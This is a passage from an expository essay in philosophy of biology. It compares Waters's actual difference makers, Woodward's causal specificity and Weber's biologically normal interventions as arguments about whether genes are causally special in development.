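| 1 | normal | 25°C | present | red |
| 2 | normal | 25°C | present | red |
| 3 | normal | 18°C | present | red |
| 4 | purple | 25°C | present | purple |
| 5 | purple | 25°C | present | purple |
| 6 | purple | 18°C | present | red |

The gene still causes eye colour, and eye colour still varies. But changing the variant makes no difference at 18°C, so the relationship no longer holds across all the temperatures in the population. The gene also fails test (a), because flies 4 and 6 have the same variant but different eye colours. The result of test (b) depends on which fly supplies the variant. If all six flies had the normal variant, they would all have red eyes, but if all six had the purple one, the four warm flies would have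 purple eyes and the two cool ones red. Kõiv takes the test to cover every value found in the population, and on that reading the gene fails. It also fails test (c), since raising fly 6 at 25°C would have made its eyes purple.

The gene is now *an* actual difference maker rather than *the* actual difference maker. It meets the weaker conditions because the relationship still holds at 25°C, and giving fly 4 the normal variant would still make its eyes red. Temperature meets them too, since fly 4 would also have had red eyes if the student had raised it at 18°C. The enzyme remains a potential difference maker. Waters's definitions don't rank the gene above temperature here, so a defender of genes would need another reason to do so.

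If the student had raised all six flies at 18°C, they would all have red eyes. Eye colour would then have no actual difference maker, even though the flies' genes would vary just as much. Kõiv makes the same point about obesity with two imaginary groups of eight people, each containing the same set of genotypes. In one group, genotype accounts for some of the difference between those who are obese and those who are not. In the other, everyone eats only as many calories as the body needs, so nobody is obese and the genes cause no actual difference. Height is a real example. Its heritability, roughly the share of its variation that goes with genetic differences, is higher in richer populations than in poorer ones, even where the populations do not differ genetically.

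### What actual difference makers leave unexplained

A potential difference maker may still help to explain why individuals differ. In the first group of flies, the uniform warmth is one reason there are two eye colours at all. Ward makes this point with a photograph of a dress that went viral in 2015 because some people saw it as blue and black and others as white and gold. People's differing assumptions about the lighting in the picture are an actual difference maker. The photograph's colours are the same for everybody, yet the disagreement effectively disappeared when researchers shifted them away from the blues and yellows typical of daylight. Ward concludes that an explanation of variation should sometimes cite a cause that does not vary. She adds that Waters could agree, since he asks which causes biologists single out, not which have any explanatory value.

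Her second objection concerns the phrase "partially accounts". A cause can pass Waters's test even if every swap would make the individuals more different. Suppose a population contains just two of the plants discussed in connection with Griffiths, one with variant A in poor soil (20 cm) and one with variant B in rich soil (30 cm), so that they differ by 10 cm. If both had A, their heights would be 20 and 40 cm, and if both had B, 10 and 30 cm. Either way, the gap would double. The gene passes the test because swapping variants changes the heights, but it is odd to say that it accounts for part of a gap that it narrows. On Ward's own account, therefore, something is a cause of variation only if some intervention on it would reduce the variation.

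This objection matters for traits like height, where several causes vary together and may offset one another. It has little force in the two cases Waters relies on most, because only one relevant cause varies in each.

### Morgan's flies and a bacterium's RNA

Waters's first case is eye colour in the fruit flies of Morgan's laboratory. Northcott (2009) reports in *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?* that eye colour had many potential difference makers, but only one gene varied in the experimental population, and its variation fully explained the variation in colour. That gene was therefore the actual difference maker.

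When red-eyed females were crossed with purple-eyed males, all the offspring had red eyes, so eye colour had no actual difference maker within that generation. If those offspring mate with one another, about a quarter of their young will have purple eyes. Some of the red-eyed young will have two normal copies of the gene and others only one. This does not disqualify the gene, because test (a) requires flies with the same genes to have the same eye colour but allows flies with different genes to have the same colour too.

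So little else varied because laboratories breed animals like fruit flies to be relatively uniform genetically, as *How Biological Technology Should Inform the Causal Selection Debate* notes, and a geneticist who wants to trace one gene will keep other causes as constant as possible. Wild flies differ in many genes and grow up in different conditions, so one would expect to find several actual difference makers among them and no single one that accounts for all the differences. Northcott objects that whoever chooses the population has partly chosen the cause. Waters replies that although our interests determine which effect we ask about, what causes that effect is a matter of fact.

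The second case is more important for the parity debate, because it concerns what genes do inside a cell. Here the population is the RNA molecules in a single bacterium, and the effect is the order of their bases. These RNAs differ in sequence because the cell copied them from different stretches of DNA. If they had all come from the same stretch, they would be alike. By contrast, the polymerase molecules that made them do not vary in any way that affects the sequence. If two polymerase molecules had each made the other's RNA, both sequences would have been the same.

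DNA is therefore the actual difference maker for the bacterium's RNA sequences, and polymerase is a potential difference maker. An error-prone polymerase would change the sequences, but if the bacterium has none, polymerase does not explain why its RNAs differ from one another. Waters applies the same reasoning to the next step, where messenger RNA is the actual difference maker for the bacterium's protein sequences.

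Strictly speaking, even this case is an approximation. Polymerases occasionally insert a wrong base, so two RNAs from the same DNA are not always identical. Bacteria also have some ways of modifying RNA, as Stotz (2006) points out in *Molecular Epigenesis*, replying to Waters's account, which she had read before it was published. Still, the approximation is good, and it clarifies the idea that DNA determines *which* RNA a bacterium makes while the polymerase determines whether it makes one.

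### Why splicing makes the account more complicated

The simple claim fails in animals, plants and fungi. Suppose a gene has three exons, and a cell sometimes joins all three and sometimes leaves out the second. The same stretch of DNA then yields two different messenger RNAs, so DNA fails test (a). It also fails test (c), because the proteins and RNAs that direct the splicing vary, and swapping them would change the product. Both the DNA and these splicing agents are actual difference makers, and neither is *the* actual difference maker. Such alternative splicing is common. Stotz cited estimates from the time that it occurs in more than 70 percent of human genes.

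Waters knew this and responded in two ways. One was to change the effect being explained to RNA as the cell first makes it, before any splicing. DNA can then keep the role it has in bacteria. Stotz replies that in these organisms the cell starts to process an RNA while still transcribing it, so a complete, unprocessed transcript never exists. This weakens the response but does not quite defeat it, since one can still ask what determined the order of the bases as the polymerase added them. But biologists usually want to explain the finished messenger RNA, and for that Waters needs more than this first response.

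His other response was to add causal specificity, which is roughly the degree to which different states of a cause go with different states of the effect. He argues that DNA is the most specific actual difference maker in these cells, though not the only one. Suppose a cell transcribes 1,000 genes, and a splicing agent, when present, makes it leave an exon out of every transcript. If the agent is sometimes present and sometimes absent in the population, there may be 2,000 different messenger RNAs. The DNA takes 1,000 states in that population and the agent takes two, so an experimenter who set the agent could choose only between the long and short versions of an RNA, while one who chose the DNA could choose which of the 1,000 pairs the RNA belonged to.

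For Waters, the cause must actually take many different values *in the population*; it isn't enough that it could. This matters for transfer RNA, which delivers amino acids to the ribosome. If one could freely reassign which amino acid each transfer RNA carries, a single messenger RNA could yield a great many proteins, and transfer RNA would look highly specific. Waters replies, in a passage *How Biological Technology* quotes, that such variation "does not matter to biologists" unless the different transfer RNAs have existed or probably will. He contrasts biologists with physical scientists, who often try to establish relationships that hold under conditions nobody expects to occur.

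The code does vary a little in nature. In some species, the codon UGA specifies an amino acid in the mitochondria, small compartments of the cell with some DNA of their own. Elsewhere, UGA normally ends the protein. In a population that included proteins from both the mitochondria and the rest of the cell, transfer RNA could be an actual difference maker. It would still have far fewer realised states than DNA, so Waters could accept the example and keep his conclusion.

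Splicing is more of a threat, because the splicing machinery may actually take on far more states than it does in the made-up cell. Whether DNA is more specific than splicing is then an empirical question, and the answer can change with the population. Among the different products of a single gene within one animal, the DNA normally does not vary, and splicing accounts for the differences. DNA's specificity is irrelevant in that case, because DNA is not an actual difference maker.

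Stotz makes a related point about the cells of a body, which all have the same DNA, with a few exceptions such as immune cells. She asks whether DNA is supposed to make the difference between two RNAs or between the whole set of RNAs in one cell and the set in another. If the individuals are whole cells and the effect is which RNAs each contains, DNA does not vary, so the actual difference makers are the signals and proteins that activate different genes in different cells. This follows from Waters's definitions, and he can accept it, but it means that his argument supports singling out genes for only some molecular questions.

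### What Waters concludes about parity

Waters concludes that genes and the other factors in a cell are not on a par *ontologically*, meaning they differ as causes and not just in how much they interest us. If he is right, the Millean argument for parity fails, because causes that are all necessary can still differ in whether they vary and in how specifically they act. Weber thinks Waters's account ultimately fails, partly because some cells make only one protein, but even he says it goes some way towards refuting parity.

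This conclusion does not imply that genes are sufficient for anything, that the rest of the cell is not a cause, or that only genes can be actual difference makers. Some critics object that many other molecules help to determine the sequences of gene products. *How Biological Technology* replies that these critics mistake Waters's favourite example for a claim about every actual difference maker, when any variable that meets his conditions qualifies. A parity theorist could accept this and point out that splicing agents, nest temperatures and soils all qualify in some cases. But they could not then maintain that the selection of genes in Morgan's flies, or of DNA in the bacterium, was arbitrary.

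The argument also does not support what the *Stanford Encyclopedia* calls the fundamental theory of molecular genetics, according to which genes direct all life processes by supplying the information for them. The encyclopedia distinguishes this theory from a basic theory about how cells copy and use DNA, and from the laboratory methods that rely on the basic theory. The basic theory contains no general rule about how differences in proteins become differences in traits.

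In a separate 2006 paper, Waters defended gene-centred research as a way of investigating organisms. He argued that it succeeds because biologists can find and alter genes and use them to learn about many other processes, and that this success does not require genes to direct those processes. Someone who accepts full causal parity could agree, so this is a methodological defence like Schaffner's. It also fits the 2007 argument, because genes whose variants make organisms differ are convenient to alter in experiments. Stotz doubts that one can keep the usefulness of genes so separate from claims about how organisms work. She worries that writers who believe more strongly in the primacy of genes, such as Alex Rosenberg, will use Waters's more modest position to support their own.

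## Woodward: causes that give fine control over their effects

To hear the news on a radio, a person has to switch the radio on and tune it to the right station, so the switch and the tuning dial are both causes of what the person hears. But the switch only gives a choice between sound and silence, whereas the dial gives a choice among all the stations in range.

Woodward (2009), in *Causation in Biology*, describes three features of causal relations that matter to biologists: specificity, stability and proportionality. He illustrates specificity with the radio, and suggests that in a cell, RNA polymerase resembles the switch and DNA resembles the dial.

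Calcott (2017), in *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*, works through the radio example for a dial with eight settings and a switch with two positions, which makes sixteen combinations. Each setting brings in a different station when the radio is on, but turning the dial changes nothing when it is off. The dial therefore gives fine control only when the switch is on. Similarly, the order of bases in DNA makes no difference to a cell's RNA if the cell has no polymerase.

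Waters had already used specificity to rank DNA above splicing agents, and Farrell credits him with proposing it as a basis for causal selection. Waters and Woodward both took the idea from David Lewis, who had used it for a different purpose.

### From Lewis's "influence" to INF

In *Causation as Influence* (2004, first published in 2000), Lewis was trying to distinguish causes from non-causes. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Her throw broke the bottle, even though Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later if she had not thrown. This is pre-emption, as with the cigarette and the lightning.

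Lewis's answer was to consider how and when the bottle breaks, as well as whether it does. If Suzy's rock had been heavier, or if she had thrown it a little sooner or aimed at the neck, the bottle would have broken differently. The same changes to Billy's throw would have made almost no difference. In another of his examples, a sergeant and a major both shout "Advance!" at soldiers who always obey the higher rank. Either order alone would have made the soldiers advance. But they advance because of the major, since they would have retreated if he had shouted "Retreat!" and would still have advanced if only the sergeant had changed his order.

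Lewis called this pattern influence. An event C influences an event E if a substantial range of alterations to C, none too far from what actually happened, would have led to a range of alterations to E, at least some of which differ from one another. He compared this to learning how an unfamiliar machine works by wiggling one part at a time and seeing what else wiggles. Influence comes in degrees, but Lewis set the minimum so low that a cause that acts only as a switch still has some.

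Woodward turned influence into a condition that he labelled INF. Let C be a variable with possible states c₁, …, cₙ, let E be a variable with possible states e₁, …, eₘ, and let F be the mapping from one to the other, so that F(c₁) is the state of E that results from c₁. The definition, which Weber quotes in full, comes to five requirements:

1. F is a function or close to it, meaning that the same state of C does not go with different states of E on different occasions.
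2. Not too many states of C lead to the same state of E.
3. Most states of E result from some state of C.
4. F describes what would happen under interventions on C, and not merely which states have occurred together.
5. The time and place at which a state of E occurs depend in a similar way on the time and place at which the state of C occurs.

The second and third requirements are loose versions of two mathematical properties. F is one-to-one if different states of C always lead to different states of E, so that F(c₁) = F(c₂) only if c₁ = c₂. F is onto if every state of E results from some state of C. A function with both properties is bijective, and it pairs each state of C with exactly one state of E, with none left over.

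If a radio dial has four positions and each brings in a different one of the four stations in range, F is one-to-one and onto. If a fifth station starts broadcasting on a frequency the dial cannot reach, F is still one-to-one but no longer onto. If instead one of the four stations closes and its old position picks up a neighbouring station, F is onto but not one-to-one. If the dial is so loose that position 2 brings in a news station one day and a jazz station the next, F is not a function.

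Weber points out that Woodward changed Lewis's version in two ways. Woodward replaced single events with variables, which suits biology, where most claims are about what generally happens in cells of some kind. He also dropped the restriction to alterations that are not too distant. Lewis needed it because a big enough change to Billy's throw would have got his rock to the bottle first. Woodward needs it less because he compares factors that everyone already accepts as causes.

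A relation can satisfy INF to different degrees, and it is more specific when C and E have more states or when F is closer to bijective. A stretch of DNA three bases long has 64 possible sequences, while a stretch of ten bases has more than a million. Woodward gives no rule for weighing the number of states against how close F is to bijective. A dial with 100 positions and 50 stations, two positions to each station, seems to give finer control than a dial with ten positions and ten stations, but its mapping is further from one-to-one. Griffiths and several colleagues later supplied a rule by measuring specificity in bits.

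### Specificity and its neighbours

Biologists also use "specific" in another sense, which Woodward distinguishes from INF. A cause is specific in this sense if it has few kinds of effect, and an effect is specific if it has few kinds of cause. At the extreme, a cause has only one effect, and nothing else produces that effect. Smoking is far from this extreme because it causes many diseases. An enzyme that acts on only one substance is closer to it than one that acts on dozens.

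INF concerns how finely a cause controls *one* effect variable, while the one-cause-one-effect sense concerns how many variables the cause affects. If turning the radio's dial also dimmed the kitchen lights, the dial would control the choice of station as finely as before but would be less specific in the second sense.

Stability is how far a causal relation continues to hold when background conditions change. In *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*, Woodward (2006) approached it through its opposite, sensitivity. When a thrown rock squarely hits a fragile bottle, the bottle will break on a warm day or a cool one, whatever colour the thrower is wearing. But suppose Billy has promised to throw a rock if Suzy scratches her nose. She scratches it, he throws and the bottle breaks. The shattering depends on the scratching, but only as long as Billy is there and keeps his promise. People find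 it odd to say that Suzy broke the bottle by scratching her nose, and Woodward thinks this is partly because the relation is so sensitive.

Proportionality concerns how much detail to include when describing a cause. If a pigeon trained to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet card, it is better to say that the pigeon pecked because the card was red than because it was scarlet, since any other shade of red would have had the same result.

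Even for a single gene, a causal relation can be stable without being very specific. Huntington's disease results from an abnormal gene on the fourth chromosome in which the bases CAG repeat too many times. People with forty or more repeats will develop the disease in almost any conditions, provided they live long enough, so the relation is very stable. But it is not very specific in the sense of INF, because the gene acts as a switch: it is normal or expanded, and the person gets the disease or does not. Giving the exact number of repeats would not make the relation more specific. Both 45 and 50 repeats lead to the disease, so the extra detail would be out of proportion to the effect.

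The exact number of repeats does affect when the illness starts, and people with more repeats tend to fall ill younger. The gene has finer control over the age of onset because many of its states go with different ages. But this relation is less stable, because other genes and the environment also affect the age of onset, and two people with the same number of repeats can fall ill years apart.

### From DNA to protein, one step at a time

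Weber applies INF to each step in the making of a protein. He treats the order of bases or amino acids at each stage as a variable and asks what sort of mapping connects it to the next:

| Step | Mapping | Does INF hold? |
|---|---|---|
| DNA to DNA (replication) | one-to-one and onto | yes |
| DNA to RNA in bacteria | one-to-one and onto | yes |
| RNA to DNA (reverse transcription) | one-to-one and onto | yes |
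| DNA to first transcript in cells with nuclei | one-to-one and onto | yes |
| First transcript to messenger RNA in cells with nuclei | not a function | no |
| Exons of the transcript to parts of the protein | onto, but many-to-one | yes |
| Messenger RNA to protein | onto, but many-to-one | yes |

The first four steps are bijective because bases pair in fixed ways. They include reverse transcription, which some viruses use to copy their RNA into DNA. The last two rows concern proteins as the ribosome makes them, before enzymes alter them.

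Messenger RNA maps onto protein many-to-one because the genetic code is redundant. Histidine has two codons, leucine six and methionine one, so 2 × 6 × 1 = 12 different stretches of messenger RNA encode the short chain histidine–leucine–methionine. For a whole protein, the number of equivalent messengers is enormous, which fits poorly with Woodward's requirement that not too many states of the cause lead to the same effect. Weber still counts the step from messenger RNA to protein as an instance of INF, which seems reasonable because the number of different proteins that changes to the messenger RNA could produce is vastly larger still.

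The step from transcript to messenger RNA is an exception because, with alternative splicing, the transcript alone does not determine which messenger RNA results. Weber adds that this step is not really a candidate for INF anyway, because INF relates a cause to a distinct effect, and the exons in the messenger RNA are the same pieces of molecule that were in the transcript.

Whether this step is a function also depends on what one holds fixed. If a tissue always spliced a given transcript in the same way, the transcript would be enough to determine the messenger RNA. Position 3 on a radio's dial likewise always brings in the same station only if nobody touches the switch. The mapping would also be close to a function if one treated the transcript and the splicing agents together as the cause. But splicing varies from tissue to tissue, while the rules of base pairing do not, so Weber has good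 reason to treat the two steps differently.

Splicing also preserves much of the specificity. The order of bases in an exon often determines the order of amino acids in one part of the protein, whichever other exons the cell includes.

INF also helps with the case of an error-prone polymerase, which would change the sequence of a cell's RNA. *Causal Specificity, Biological Possibility and Non-parity* claims that nobody could manipulate the sequence of a protein by tampering with the polymerase. Taken literally, this is too strong, since tampering can disrupt the sequence. But if the errors were random, the same faulty enzyme would produce different sequences on different occasions, so it would not give an experimenter the fine control needed to obtain a protein of her choice.

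### The central dogma as a claim about specificity

Before Woodward formulated INF, Weber (2006), in *The Central Dogma as a Thesis of Causal Specificity*, used specificity to interpret Francis Crick's central dogma. Crick was trying to explain how cells make thousands of kinds of protein. If each kind needed its own enzyme to assemble it, that enzyme, also a protein, would need another enzyme, and so on without end. A limited set of enzymes therefore had to assemble all the proteins, and something else had to determine the order of the amino acids. In Woodward's terms, a cause with only a few states cannot determine which of thousands of effects occurs.

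Crick's solution, the sequence hypothesis, was that the order of bases in a piece of nucleic acid is a code for the order of amino acids in a protein. Under the central dogma, information can pass from nucleic acid to nucleic acid or protein, but cannot get out of a protein again. Crick defined information as the determination of sequence, so Weber thinks one can restate both hypotheses as claims about causes, without mentioning information.

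The evidence Crick found most telling came from Heinz Fraenkel-Conrat's work on the tobacco mosaic virus, which consists of RNA in a coat of protein. Fraenkel-Conrat separated the two and built hybrid particles with the RNA of a strain called HR and the coats of other strains. An antiserum against HR protein had no effect on these hybrids, as expected from their coats. But when he infected plants with them, the plants showed the symptoms of HR, and the new virus particles had HR coats. The protein of the new particles therefore depended on the RNA, which the foreign coats had not altered.

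Weber first restates Crick's hypotheses in Waters's vocabulary. In these terms, nucleic acid is *the* actual difference maker for the proteins in a cell, and protein is not the actual difference maker for either proteins or nucleic acids. Because of splicing, this version fits bacteria better than animals, plants and fungi, so Weber uses specificity to make a weaker claim. He argues that many things in a cell may affect the sequence of a protein, but nucleic acids have by far the most states that lead to different sequences. He returned to the question in 2017, using INF, and concluded that a version of the central dogma held despite everything biologists had since discovered about RNA processing, because exons still specify parts of proteins.

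Fraenkel-Conrat's experiment supports the claim about difference making better than the claim about specificity. In Weber's analysis, each variable has only two values, HR and not HR. That is enough to show that RNA makes a difference to protein, but a cause that worked only as an on/off switch could produce the same kind of result. The evidence that RNA gives fine control over protein came mostly in the 1960s, when biologists worked out which codon goes with which amino acid.

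Woodward also notices this connection with Crick. He observes that biologists tend to describe a structure as carrying information when it is a specific cause of something. If he is right, the long search for a kind of information that only genes have may have been, in part, an attempt to describe this causal difference.

### A scale in place of a divide

Weber thinks people had framed the parity debate as a choice between two options. Either DNA has some causal property that everything else in the cell lacks, or it has no such property and the parity thesis is true. His "middle ground" is to rank the parts of a cell by how specifically they act on its proteins.

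RNA polymerases come near the bottom of the ranking. Cells with nuclei typically have three kinds, and for any one gene, either one of them transcribes it or none does. Splicing agents rank higher because different combinations can produce many different proteins from the same gene. But even several hundred proteins is very few compared with the number one could make by changing the gene's sequence. Weber thinks the most specific factors other than nucleic acids may be chemical marks, such as methylation, on DNA and the proteins it winds around. Different patterns of marks go with different patterns of gene activity.

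A cause whose states mostly lead to the same effect will score low on INF, however many states it has. INF therefore meets Griffiths's objection to counting possible genomes.

In 2006 Weber excluded environmental factors from the ranking because they usually vary continuously, but he later reported that Woodward allows for continuous variables. The temperature of a crocodile's nest, for example, varies continuously, but the young can only be male or female. Temperature is therefore an unspecific cause of their sex, even though it has more possible states than any gene.

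Specificity also satisfies Oyama's demand that biologists judge all the causes of development by the same standard. As Farrell notes, accounts like Woodward's rely on general dimensions along which causal relations vary, not on peculiarities of particular causes. One can ask how many outcomes a gene, a splicing agent or a nest can select among, without assuming beforehand that the gene will rank highest. Calcott remarks that developmental systems theorists should welcome such criteria, provided people apply them consistently. The criteria would also give causal selection the kind of basis that Mill and Lewis doubted it had. Stegmann (2014), in *Causal control and genetic causation*, lists Woodward and Weber among those who think that distinctions between causes can reflect the causal processes themselves.

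How much of the parity thesis this refutes depends on how the thesis is read. A scale of specificity contradicts the claim that genes and other factors contribute in just the same way. But it fits rather well with Griffiths and Knight's denial that genes and other factors form two fundamental kinds, since a scale has no obvious dividing point. Weber could find no principled minimum number of states above two that a cause must have to count as specific.

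The ranking also depends on the effect. DNA ranks high as a cause of a protein's sequence, but that does not make it a specific cause of how much protein the cell produces or of the shape of a wing. The ranking depends on which changes are counted too, so Weber can object that transfer RNA would rank as high as DNA if every imaginable change were allowed.

### What Woodward claims for specificity

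Woodward's own claims are fairly modest. He understands the parity thesis as the claim that there is "no principled basis" for distinguishing the causal roles of different factors in development, and he suggests that specificity may provide such a basis for protein synthesis. He is mainly concerned with what it means to call DNA a specific cause of RNA, and he allows that RNA may have other specific causes too. He also does not assume that genes have stable relations to the large-scale traits of organisms. If such relations are rare, he says, biologists still need the notion of stability to express that fact.

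Woodward explains why these distinctions matter in terms of control. Someone who wants one outcome out of many will do better with a specific cause, as a radio listener does with the dial. But he does not think specific causes are always more important or more worth studying. A public health official may prefer to act on an unspecific cause such as smoking, because reducing it prevents many harms at once.

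Woodward also suggested that specificity might clarify embryologists' distinction between instructive and permissive causes. In 1924 Hans Spemann and Hilde Mangold transplanted a small cluster of cells into a salamander embryo, which then grew a second head. Biologists at first supposed that the transplanted cells had instructed their neighbours how to build one. Further experiments showed that the neighbouring cells already had this ability and that the transplant had only triggered it. Woodward proposed that permissive causes like this one are generally less specific than instructive causes.

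Calcott thinks this comparison leaves out how the two kinds of cause work together. One can compare how finely a radio's dial and switch control the sound, but one can also ask how the switch affects the dial's control. The switch determines whether turning the dial changes the sound at all. In an embryo, the corresponding question is why the cells respond to a signal in one way and not another. Calcott argues that the answer often lies in the DNA that regulates when genes are active, and that philosophers who look only at the DNA that specifies proteins have overlooked much of what is distinctive about genes as causes.

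## Weber: only variation that living organisms can undergo counts

Weber uses INF, Woodward's condition for fine control, to rank the parts of a cell, but he thinks the ranking goes wrong if every physically possible change counts. He argues that transfer RNA, which brings amino acids to the ribosome, would then be as specific a cause of a protein's sequence as DNA is. Biologists have traditionally regarded transfer RNA as machinery, not as a carrier of information.

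### Any protein from one messenger

A messenger RNA with the three codons CAC UUA AUG normally gives the chain histidine–leucine–methionine. An experimenter who rewrites the messenger can put any of the 20 amino acids in each position, so she can make 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 different chains. She could instead leave the messenger alone and change which amino acids the transfer RNAs carry. If the one that pairs with CAC carries glycine, the ribosome makes glycine–leucine–methionine. She can load each of the three transfer RNAs with any of the 20 amino acids, so she can again make all 8,000 chains.

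The transfer RNAs even meet the standard of INF slightly better than the messengers do. The 61 × 61 × 61 = 226,981 three-codon messengers without a stop codon produce only 8,000 different chains, whereas each way of loading these three transfer RNAs produces a different chain.

Repeated codons complicate this. If the messenger is UUU UUU UUU, the same kind of transfer RNA serves all three positions, and reloading it gives only 20 chains, such as three glycines or three histidines. Any messenger with more than 61 codons before its stop codon must repeat some of them, so this problem arises for nearly all real proteins. But the experimenter could swap the transfer RNAs while the ribosome is working, so that UUU brings histidine at the first step, leucine at the second and methionine at the third. Weber credits this point to Stegmann. By swapping them at every step, the experimenter could get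 any chain of three from any messenger of three codons. She could do the same by altering the enzymes that load the transfer RNAs. She could not make a chain longer than the messenger allows, though Weber suspects there may be a way round this too.

Nobody can perform these swaps today, but interventionism does not require that anyone can. INF therefore fails to single out DNA and messenger RNA.

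One could add Waters's criterion to specificity and require a cause to be both specific and actually varying. This would usually exclude transfer RNA, which is rarely an actual difference maker because the genetic code hardly varies in nature. Weber rejects this combination because it makes the special role of genes depend on which population one chooses. For example, some cells make only one protein and their genes do not vary in the relevant way, but those genes seem to do the same job as in other cells.

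### Small changes and cheap explanations

Weber considers bringing back Lewis's restriction to "not too distant" alterations, which Woodward had dropped. Getting a new protein by changing messenger RNA seems to take a much smaller alteration than getting it by changing transfer RNA. Altering a single messenger molecule once is enough for every ribosome that reads it afterwards to make the new protein, whereas the transfer RNA route requires replacing many molecules, perhaps at every step.

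Weber asks why the size of the change should matter. Lewis needed small changes to distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's, but nothing in the cell corresponds to Billy's throw. Messenger RNA and transfer RNAs are both necessary, and neither pre-empts the other. It is also unclear how to measure the size of an intervention, or even how to count interventions.

He then turns to a theory of explanation that might explain why small changes matter. In *The Causal Economy Approach to Scientific Explanation*, Franklin-Hall proposes that a good explanation strikes the best balance between ruling out few ways the world might be and making the event secure. An event is more secure when it would still have happened if other things had gone differently. Suppose a ball ends up at the bottom of a bowl. Saying that someone released it somewhere inside the rim rules out fewer possibilities than giving the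 exact spot, and the ball would have ended up at the bottom either way.

She measures delivery by comparing possible worlds that differ slightly from ours. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 such worlds and that the forest burns in 10 of them. If we make sure that the cigarette falls in all 100, the forest burns in 95, so the cigarette provides a "stability boost" of 95 − 10 = 85. Oxygen was already present in all 100, so ensuring its presence changes nothing and its boost is zero. In a factory that normally keeps oxygen out, oxygen would be missing from many of the nearby worlds, so ensuring its presence could provide a large boost.

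Weber doubts that this helps with proteins. The cell needs both the messenger RNA and the transfer RNAs to make the protein, so he thinks both provide about the same boost. He also sees no reason why one should take more to describe than the other. Besides, her theory explains what made a given event secure, while he wants to know how the protein would have differed if the molecules had been different.

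The point about equal boosts seems too hasty, because Franklin-Hall compares what happens across nearby worlds, not a factor's presence with its absence. A cell's transfer RNAs are much the same in nearly all of those worlds, like the oxygen in the forest, whereas a slightly different history could easily have put another messenger RNA at the ribosome. Her theory would therefore often favour the messenger RNA. It would not support a general preference for genes, however, and *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy* rejects both that preference and Mill's scepticism. On her view, a mammal's sex has a genetic explanation, but a turtle's has an environmental one, because the egg could easily have been in a warmer or cooler part of the nest.

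### The failed student

Weber's own solution is that some hypothetical changes are irrelevant to biological explanation, however small they are. He takes the idea of relevance from Hitchcock and Knobe's *Cause and Norm* (2009). In one of their examples, a student fails a test and wonders what could have prevented it. She would not have failed if a lion had eaten the teacher, if the Earth's gravity had suddenly stopped, or if she hadn't stayed out drinking the night before. All three statements are true, but only the last is worth her time, because she can learn from it what to do differently, so she blames the drinking.

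In another case, a department keeps some pens for its administrators. A professor takes one, against the rules, and later none are left. People say that the professor caused the shortage, because she should have acted differently. Hitchcock and Knobe explain such judgements by norms, which for them include both what usually happens and what ought to happen. Norms affect which alternatives seem relevant, and those alternatives affect what people call the cause.

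Weber wants a biological counterpart to Hitchcock and Knobe's notion of normality, but he says that his is neither statistical nor value-laden, whereas theirs has both elements. He keeps the more general idea that an explanation depends on a limited set of alternatives, but he needs a different reason for where he draws the limits. His reason is that the aim in much of biology is to explain how organisms stay alive, grow and reproduce, so the relevant changes are those an organism can survive.

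### Two conditions and a selection procedure

A biologically normal intervention is an intervention in Woodward's sense that meets two further conditions:

1. It could also result from a natural process, such as a spontaneous mutation, a copying error or the movement of a stretch of DNA to another place in the genome.
2. It is compatible with the continued existence of the organism or other biological entity in question.

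The first condition does not exclude genetic engineering. If an engineer makes a change that a mutation could also have made, the change counts.

In the three-codon example, a mutation in the gene can turn CAC into CAA, which puts glutamine in place of histidine in this one protein. Cells often survive such changes. Loading all the transfer RNAs for CAC with glutamine would have the same effect on this protein, but the cell would then put glutamine wherever any of its messenger RNAs had CAC. The resulting faulty proteins would kill it, which violates the second condition. One could instead replace only the transfer RNA that is about to reach this ribosome, and remove the replacement afterwards. The cell would survive, but no known natural process does this, so it violates the first condition.

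Weber's procedure for selecting the causes of a protein's sequence has three steps:

1. List all the causes. They include DNA, messenger RNA, splicing agents, the machinery that edits RNAs and proteins, RNA polymerases, the RNAs and proteins of the ribosome, transfer RNAs and the enzymes that load them.
2. Keep the causes that biologically normal interventions can change. This removes the transfer RNAs and their enzymes but keeps the splicing agents.
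3. Of those that remain, choose the causes with the highest degree of INF. This leaves only DNA and messenger RNA.

Weber also rules out chemical marks such as methylation because, as far as he knows, they affect how much of a protein the cell makes and not its sequence. At the last step he rules out splicing agents because, he says, normal changes to a gene can produce many orders of magnitude more proteins than changes in splicing can.

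The second step is cruder than it needs to be, because normality is a property of particular changes rather than whole molecules, and some changes to the genetic code do occur in nature. Weber excludes evolutionary change because it normally requires the death of individuals, but it would be simpler to count how many protein sequences each cause can produce through normal changes. Transfer RNA would then score low instead of being excluded, and a few natural exceptions to the code would not undermine the argument.

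Unlike Waters's definitions, the procedure does not require actual variation. It often selects actual difference makers, because much of the variation that could normally occur does occur, but it can also select a gene that is the same in every cell under study.

### Lethal mutations

Many mutations kill the organism, so they fail the second condition. Yet a lethal mutation changes a protein's sequence in the same way a harmless one does, and a geneticist who wants to know why an embryo died may well cite it. Weber makes an exception for these cases by imagining that something else supplies the function the mutation destroyed, or neutralises a harmful function it created, so that the organism survives.

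A defender of parity can ask why we may imagine a cell that survives the loss of an essential protein but not one that survives a change in its genetic code. Weber answers that the first case is much closer to normal functioning than one in which the code changes after every step. That is probably true, but it relies on comparing how far each case departs from normal, and Weber found a similar comparison hard to justify when he discussed Lewis.

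Weber doesn't need the exception for lethal mutations to rank causes. Even if we leave out every lethal mutation, there are still vastly more survivable changes to genes than to the code. But without the exception, his account couldn't explain why biologists cite a gene when a mutation in it is fatal.

### Does transfer RNA have the job of staying the same?

Weber also appeals to biological function. He says part of the function of transfer RNAs and their enzymes is to keep the genetic code constant, whereas genes have no function of keeping their sequences constant. He leaves open what functions are. Some philosophers think they are adaptations, others that they are dispositions to survive or contributions to what a larger system can do, and he thinks all of them can accept his claim about transfer RNA.

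Weber could be accused of assuming what he needed to show. Developmental systems theorists object to dividing the cell into messages and the machinery that reads them, and he seems to draw that division again when he says that transfer RNA has the function of staying the same while genes are free to vary.

The claim about genes is also doubtful. As Shea emphasised, cells proofread and repair their DNA, and much of the machinery for this seems to exist to keep sequences unchanged. A haemoglobin gene that mutates into something useless has arguably stopped performing its function just as much as a transfer RNA that carries the wrong amino acid.

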